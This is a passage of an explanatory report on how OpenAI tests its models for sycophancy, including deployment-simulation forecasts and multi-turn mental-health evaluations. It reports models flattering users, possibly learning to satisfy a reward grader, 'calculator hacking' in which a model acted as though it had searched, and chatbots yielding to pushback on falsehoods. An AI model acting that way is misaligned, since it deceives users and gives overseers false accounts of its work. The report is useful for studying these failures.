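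A version of April's mistake could also recur here. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, but did not say whether the same automated grader produced both that reward and the test results. If it did, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, and the test would overstate the improvement. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues eases this concern, because people graded the replies and still found GPT-5 clearly less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

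In October 2025, OpenAI extended its tests to emotional reliance in an addendum to the system card. It reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Georgetown Law (2025) questioned the promises that came with this work.

The same month, however, OpenAI had a commercial incentive to increase daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. Turley's message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily use, one of the measures that had favoured HH, was therefore still a company target six months later, but this does not show that OpenAI relaxed its sycophancy checks.

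### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has since developed a test that would have suited HH better than fixed prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count the bad replies. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. Two of the researchers, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier led the 2024 experiments with simulated users.

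The prompts come from ordinary people, including some who share a novel or a business plan and hope for praise. The score does not depend on whether they like the answer. The method also includes an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. In a retrospective test, that search would have found "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something.

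*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares these forecasts with an existing test built from difficult prompts, which OpenAI says it uses in launch decisions. The comparison covered 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because they had drawn no unsafe replies from either model.

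That result bears on Adler's question because, even for well-defined content that OpenAI had tested for years, the usual kind of offline test did not reliably predict what would change after release. HH's flattery was far more common than this content, so it would have been easier to detect, but a conventional sycophancy test could still have misled OpenAI if the test prompts were unlike real conversations.

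For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts across 20 categories were no more accurate on average than a forecast of no change, although they were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed most. The simulation also underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and expect engineers to fix those differences.

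The 20 categories do not include sycophancy. The closest is emotional reliance, which the simulation forecast poorly. It predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The method generates only one new reply per conversation, so it may miss behaviour that develops over several turns, although in early experiments the researchers saw little benefit from simulating more turns. HH often flattered people in its first reply, so this limit would have mattered less in April 2025 than in a case like Brooks's three-week delusion.

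Outsiders cannot easily run the same test because the conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. As a substitute, the researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough outside check on a large change, provided the auditors write a grader for sycophancy.

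### OpenAI's models in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users respond to what the model says, and graders check every reply. Astra broke OpenAI's safety policies less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. The tests address a weakness that Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan had found in GPT-5, which handled single messages well but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

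They measure policy violations, however, and a model can call a mediocre novel brilliant without violating a safety policy. OpenAI also cautions that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and prompts. Comparing Astra's results with GPT-5's 0.052 therefore cannot show whether flattery has continued to fall.

Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations before OpenAI's staff could use it widely. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and capacity to act on its own, not because of flattery. Still, the company now lets some tests of behaviour block a model, whereas in April 2025 only its safety evaluations could.

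A test of single replies would also miss chatbots that give in when a user persists. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports on research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, but gave in after a few rounds of pushback. One of the universities said that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

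According to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (September 2026), people find recent versions of ChatGPT less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but Reddit users disagree about whether AI has become less sycophantic.
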